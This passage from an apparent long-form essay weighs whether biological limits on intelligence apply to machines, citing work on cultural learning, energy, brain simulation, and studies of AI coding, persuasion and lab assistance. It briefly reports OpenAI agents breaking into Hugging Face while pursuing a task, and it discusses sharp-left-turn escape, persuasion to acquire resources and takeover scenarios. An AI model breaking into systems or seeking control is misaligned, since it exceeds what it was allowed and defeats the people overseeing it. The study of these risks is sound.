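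The two accounts therefore differ over how well people understand their own technology. If individual reasoning produced it, at least some users should know why it works. Boyd and colleagues cite Fijian women who avoid certain fish during pregnancy. The taboos protect the women from toxins, but they give quite different reasons for following them. In experiments, children copy visibly unnecessary steps when opening a puzzle box, while chimpanzees mostly skip them. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* recounts Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and needs long soaking and toasting to make it safe. Someone who reasoned from experience might shorten the process and slowly be poisoned, because people cannot taste the small amounts of cyanide that cause harm over years.

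These examples show that reasoning alone did not produce every useful practice, but they are selected cases, as is the armadillo hunt, which favours Pinker. Most technology probably involves both individual reasoning and accumulated culture.

Both sides accept that human-level culture needs an unusual brain. Boyd and colleagues think that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, and note that chimpanzees raised by humans do not become cultural beings. They also suggest that a growing store of knowledge favoured larger brains to hold it, which may explain why brains grew rapidly over the last 500,000 years. Pinker likewise gives learning a central role, reporting that hunter-gatherer men eat more than they produce until age 18 and reach peak output at 32.

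MacLean (2016) separates the question of what culture has done for human thinking from the question of how humans became so cultural. The history of technology bears mainly on the first question. Brains may still explain much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees even if culture explains most of the increase in human power over the last 10,000 years, because the knowledge could not have accumulated without human brains.

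### From human culture to machines

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, makes an argument about machines similar to the cultural account. He argues that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, spread across many people and firms, and that others copy or buy most of the useful ones. A single AI project would therefore be unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, because it would have to produce alone the innovations that normally come from a whole economy.

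Hanson's argument is an objection to a sudden takeover by one system, not to fast growth. He has suggested that the world economy might double every week to every month after a transition comparable to the arrival of farming or industry. His argument is weaker if innovations stop spreading. AI companies keep some methods secret, and a company whose systems made thousands of small improvements could pull ahead if it shared them only internally.

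Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a different argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is the idea that AI systems might suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, and escape control. Pope points out that animals learn in two ways, through genetic change over generations and through experience during their lives. Learning from experience is much faster, but before culture, almost everything an animal had learned this way was lost when it died. Human ancestors then found a way to pass on what they learned, and it began to accumulate. On this view, the human leap came from this new way of passing on learning rather than from a small improvement in the brain.

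AI training already has such a channel. A model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, store what it learns, and developers can copy them or train a successor on the model's output. Models also learn from the written record of human culture. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect the same leap again. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a sudden jump from human history alone, but AI systems may not use the channel fully. A model can lose a solution it worked out during a task unless someone saves it, so better ways of keeping such knowledge could still produce a jump, though probably a smaller one. Pope also accepts that AI systems could speed up progress by doing AI research.

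Supporters can use the cultural account to argue that if human power came from sharing knowledge, machines that share it better might progress faster than people. Geoffrey Hinton has argued that many copies of one neural network can learn from different experiences and then combine the changes, so that each copy gains what the others learned. Pinker estimates that a typical English speaker can produce at least 10²⁰ different sentences, so choosing one conveys about 66 bits of information. Copying a model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each transfers 1.6 trillion bits, as much as 24 billion such sentences. Much of that information would not be new or useful, and models with different designs cannot simply combine their parameters. Even so, copying a model can pass on an entire skill in minutes, which no human teacher can do.

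Henrich's equation gives a rough idea of which advantages would matter most. With 4,000 human learners and a skill for which α is 8 times β, the average skill rises by 0.87β per generation. If copying were perfect, α would be zero and the gain would be 8.9β, about ten times as large. Increasing the population a thousandfold as well would raise the gain only to 15.8β, because the gain depends on the logarithm of N. Shortening the generation would matter more. If each round of learning and copying took a day instead of 25 years, about 9,000 rounds would fit into one human generation.

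In the same equation, if all the copies think alike and make the same attempts, β is close to zero and extra copies add almost nothing. The supporters' argument therefore requires variety among the AI systems as well as large numbers of them. Copying the best attempt also requires knowing which one it was. A day is long enough to find out whether a program runs faster, but not whether a drug is safe.

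Greater individual ability could also reduce the need for culture. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a computer model in which social learning took hold only among agents of intermediate ability. Agents with little ability had nothing reliable to teach one another, and very capable ones hardly needed to learn from others. The most capable agents might do well alone, but only on problems they could solve from their own observations. A superintelligence would still have to rely on other systems or on people for anything that required experience from many places.

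## Whether limits on animals apply to machines

The biological objections apply to AI only if machines have the same limits as animals. One limit on animal learning already does not apply, because machines can copy a skill in minutes, and others may not apply either. For example, fruit flies bred for better learning survived less well as larvae when food was scarce, but a computer does not have to compete for food. The table lists five limits on animals and their nearest counterparts in machines.

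| Limit on animals | Do machines share it? | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The brain takes energy from the rest of the body | Only in part | Electricity, chips and money |
| Difficult births and long childhoods | No | Training time, data and construction |
| Slow nerve signals | No | Moving data between chips, waiting for experiments |
| Knowledge dies with the learner | Mostly not | Lessons that nobody saves |
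| Selection favours offspring, not intelligence | No | Selection for test scores and sales |

### Energy, growth and speed

An animal with a larger brain has to eat more or spend less energy on its other organs, its growth or its young, whereas a company can buy more electricity for its machines. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, draws up to 700 watts, at least 35 times as much as a human brain and about seven times as much as a whole person at rest. Companies run many thousands of these chips together.

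Energy therefore does not hold machines near the human level, but it could limit their growth at a much larger scale. Suppose that every year developers triple the computing power of their largest training run and chips do 40 per cent more computation per unit of energy. If the first run draws 100 megawatts, a run of the same length ten years later would draw about 200 gigawatts, more than 40 per cent of the electricity the United States now uses. Efficiency would have to improve faster or growth would have to slow. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, a contributor to the collection by Eden and colleagues, asks how much the need to gather resources would slow a self-improving AI. The answer depends on how much of the improvement comes from software.

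Machines also have no birth canal to limit their size. Training, their nearest equivalent to childhood, takes months rather than decades, and developers train a model once for all its copies. But machines need far more experience than people do to learn the same thing. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a teenager needs roughly 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving car company Waymo needed.

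Tom Davidson, who with Eth argued that software alone could drive an explosion, expects AI researchers to solve this problem quickly. He argues that humans prove learning from little data is possible, and that a system that learned efficiently in many digital fields might need only a little experience of the physical world. Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist, because it is still in experts' heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to add several years.

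Neither forecast is based on a measurement. The human example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how long engineers would take to achieve it in machines. Reed's argument is most convincing for skills that take years to judge, such as running a company well, because no one can collect that experience faster.

Signal speed is a clearer advantage for machines. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres per second, and many in the brain are far slower. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres, so computers on opposite sides of a continent could exchange signals almost as quickly as distant parts of one brain. However, engineers still struggle to move data between chips fast enough, and faster signals do not speed up laboratory experiments that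 have to wait for cells to grow.

### Death and selection

As Pope pointed out, most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but developers can preserve what an AI model learns by copying its parameters. However, they usually fix those parameters before releasing the model, so it may not retain what it works out during a task, whereas an animal's brain keeps changing throughout its life. Copying also preserves mistakes. If a model misjudges the safety of a drug, all its copies are likely to make the same error.

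The trade-offs that may have stopped flies from becoming smarter need not stop machines, because developers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead. They can fund a system that loses money for years if they expect its successors to be valuable.

Developers also select, though, by keeping the changes that raise test scores or attract customers. These may differ from the changes that would make a system more intelligent. Improvement could also slow if customers stopped paying for it.

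### Bray on living cells and computers

In *Brain vs. Machine* (2011), the Cambridge biologist Dennis Bray asked separately whether machines can do what brains do and whether they work in the same way. He thought that within a decade machines could match people at any specified intellectual task except being conscious, but that scientists were still "in the dark ages" when it came to reproducing a working human brain.

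His chapter in the book edited by Eden and colleagues explains the difference. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and synapses grow and shrink as an animal learns. Some computation seems to happen within a single branch of a neuron. Hormones, blood flow and cells other than neurons also affect what the brain does. Nobody has a complete map of the connections even in the part of a mouse's brain that handles smell, which is relatively orderly.

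Bray's best example is a simulation that IBM announced in 2009, with a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, at least as many as in a cat's brain. It produced waves of activity, but it could not smell food or tell day from night. It had almost no contact with the outside world, and its connections never changed. A cat's brain forms its connections as the animal grows and keeps adjusting them in response to experience.

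The simulation is good evidence that size alone does not produce intelligence. It is weaker evidence against today's AI, because training supplies part of what the simulation lacked. A language model starts with random connections, which training adjusts using huge amounts of text. This is a crude substitute for growing up, but it has been enough for machines to hold conversations, which Bray listed in 2011 as an unsolved problem.

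In a reply printed after the chapter, Koene argues that a model needs only the details that affect the results it is meant to reproduce. If a molecule merely switches a neuron from one mode to another, a single bit can represent it. Bray had also described a man with the nerve disease ALS who asked why it was still incurable if scientists understood the brain well enough to rebuild it. Koene answers that repairing something is often harder than replacing it, and that engineers who can design a chip usually do not fix a broken one. But nobody will know which details a copy of a brain can omit until someone builds one that works.

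Theory does not settle the matter either. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Life a Form of Computation?* explains that any computer can emulate any other, though perhaps extremely slowly. John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine needs 63 billion steps to copy itself, and nobody ran it until 1994. The emulation principle applies to the brain only if what the brain does is computation. Brette (2026), in *Brains beyond computers*, objects that living organisms, unlike machines, are not made by someone for a purpose. But this difference in origin does not by itself mean that machines and organisms differ in ability.

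Bray's argument mainly weakens Chalmers's suggestion that people could reach human-level AI by simulating a brain, and it leaves machine learning open as a route. It also makes the biological record harder for either side to use, because the more machines differ from brains, the less we can infer about them from how brains help or burden animals.

Bray thinks evolution may be the most important thing machines lack. When IBM's computer Watson beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the audience laughed at its oddly precise bet of $6,435, but Watson had no feelings about the laughter. Bray thinks machines are unlikely to compete directly with living brains unless their designers add some form of natural selection. OpenAI's agents are a limited counterexample, because they broke into Hugging Face without any evolved drive to survive. A system can therefore come into conflict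 with people merely by pursuing a task.

### From code to finished software

If the remaining limits on machines are mostly outside them, AI should make the largest difference in work that needs few materials and produces results that are easy to check, such as programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The tools ranged from the autocomplete programs of 2022 to the autonomous agents of late 2025.

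| What developers produced | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review code and prepare releases. They also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had not found them yet.

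The study was not a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues partly addressed this by checking two coding tools without AI, and found very small effects. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, because AI can write long programs where short ones would do. The contrast between commits and releases is therefore more informative than the seventeenfold increase in lines.

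*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time they could use Claude Opus 4.6. Monthly code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3. The study also compared developers within the same month, to exclude whatever affected everyone, and attributed a smaller gain of 1.46 times to AI.

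They consider these figures an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects. Spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month in nine months. In code from before 2022, the estimated gain from adopting AI was only 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

Reviewers became the bottleneck because the number of changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so the company let AI do more of the checking. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but some defects take longer to appear.

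### Mathematics and persuasion

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean. In 2025, another DeepMind model solved five of the six problems, and the contest's graders marked its answers. These results are verified, but some pupils could also solve the problems.

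The claims about research mathematics are far larger. Noahpinion quotes Dwarkesh Patel's statement that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize for each problem only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so no solution from 2026 can have met that standard yet. Such a result remains a claim until experts confirm the proof, which may happen much sooner, or until there is a complete proof in Lean. A Lean proof would leave little to dispute except whether the formal statement matched the original problem.

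AI's success at persuasion is more surprising, because persuasion depends on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for three weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

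Practising against the AI that had beaten them then narrowed the debaters' gap from 6 points to 4. When Hackenburg and colleagues instead limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 almost immediately. Much of its advantage therefore came from exceeding the human limit on writing speed rather than from choosing better arguments.

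In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This is some evidence for Bostrom's suggestion that a machine could use persuasion to acquire resources. But text conversations suit AI, and a donation to a well-known charity is a small request. Someone who has to approve a dangerous action can take more time, consult colleagues or ask another AI system for the opposing case.

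### The laboratory

Biology is a harder test because it requires physical skill, materials and time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others.

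Only nine people across both groups succeeded, so the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of participants who reached the stage was higher in the AI group. The models were less helpful where a task required exact information, because they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

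The participants used models from the summer of 2025, so the result may not apply to current ones. Slow experiments often have this problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised medical trial of a language model tested one released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed). The most careful studies therefore tend to test the oldest models, which may partly explain weak results in medicine and biology.

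AI could also reduce the number of experiments scientists need by choosing them better. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) supports this idea. It tested whether language models use earlier results when they choose which genes to examine next, a question on which previous studies had disagreed. Every model chose worse when it could not see which of its earlier choices had succeeded, so the models were learning from feedback.

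### A lasting limit or a delay

So far, AI has made the largest measured difference where people can judge its work quickly and easily. A program runs or fails, a computer can check a formal proof, and a study participant's opinion can change within 15 minutes. The gains are smaller where the result also depends on reviewers, laboratory work or customers. But the studies used different models and measures, so we cannot compare their percentages directly.

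One explanation is that these other requirements set a lasting limit. Another is that AI has automated only the first parts of the work and will reach the rest later. The model that Demirer and colleagues use is compatible with both. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. For a single stage at which both matter equally, finished output is

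Y = ((X^(−3) + H^(−3)) / 2)^(−1/3)

Here X is what AI produces, and H is the later work, such as reviewing and testing.

| AI's output (X) | Later work (H) | Finished output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

As long as people do the later work at their old pace, even unlimited AI output raises finished output by only 26 per cent. If AI takes over the later work too, finished output can rise tenfold. A small gain today is therefore a poor guide to the gain if the bottleneck disappears, but the equation does not predict whether it will.

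The history of technology gives some reason to expect a delay. He and colleagues compare their results with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. Noahpinion adds that technologies such as electric power often spread quickly once they are useful enough to adopt. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was doing much of the reviewing within a year of the order to double output.

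But Demirer and colleagues' results do not show the bottleneck loosening by the end of 2025. With autocomplete, commits rose by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, so a little over a quarter of the gain reached users. With the first agents, which worked alongside a developer, commits rose by 109 per cent and releases by 20 per cent, so less than a fifth of the gain reached them.

Attempts to automate expert checking have had mixed results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 scientists, who judged that 82 per cent of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But three AI reviewers together made only about 46 per cent of the specific criticisms made by a human panel. They also repeated one another far more than human reviewers did, so adding more of them brings less variety than adding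 more people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. About 54 per cent of the people surveyed found the AI reviews useful, but 49 per cent thought the reviews had missed points a human would probably have caught.

The answer probably differs between bottlenecks. Code review looks like a temporary limit, because it is a skill and there is no known reason a machine couldn't learn it. Cells will still divide at their own pace, although scientists can run many experiments at once and choose them better. Demand for consumer apps may be the hardest limit to remove, because people have limited time to use them.

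These differences affect the growth claim and the power claim unequally. An AI company that improves its own models uses the improvements itself, so weak demand for apps would slow it only by reducing its income. It can also test much of its work on computers, though experiments still need chips, and METR's report on Anthropic leaves open how much this need slows research. A system that sought control over the wider world would depend more on materials, physical work and people's decisions. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would help show how long those limits will last, as would new figures on whether software releases are catching up with the code that AI writes.
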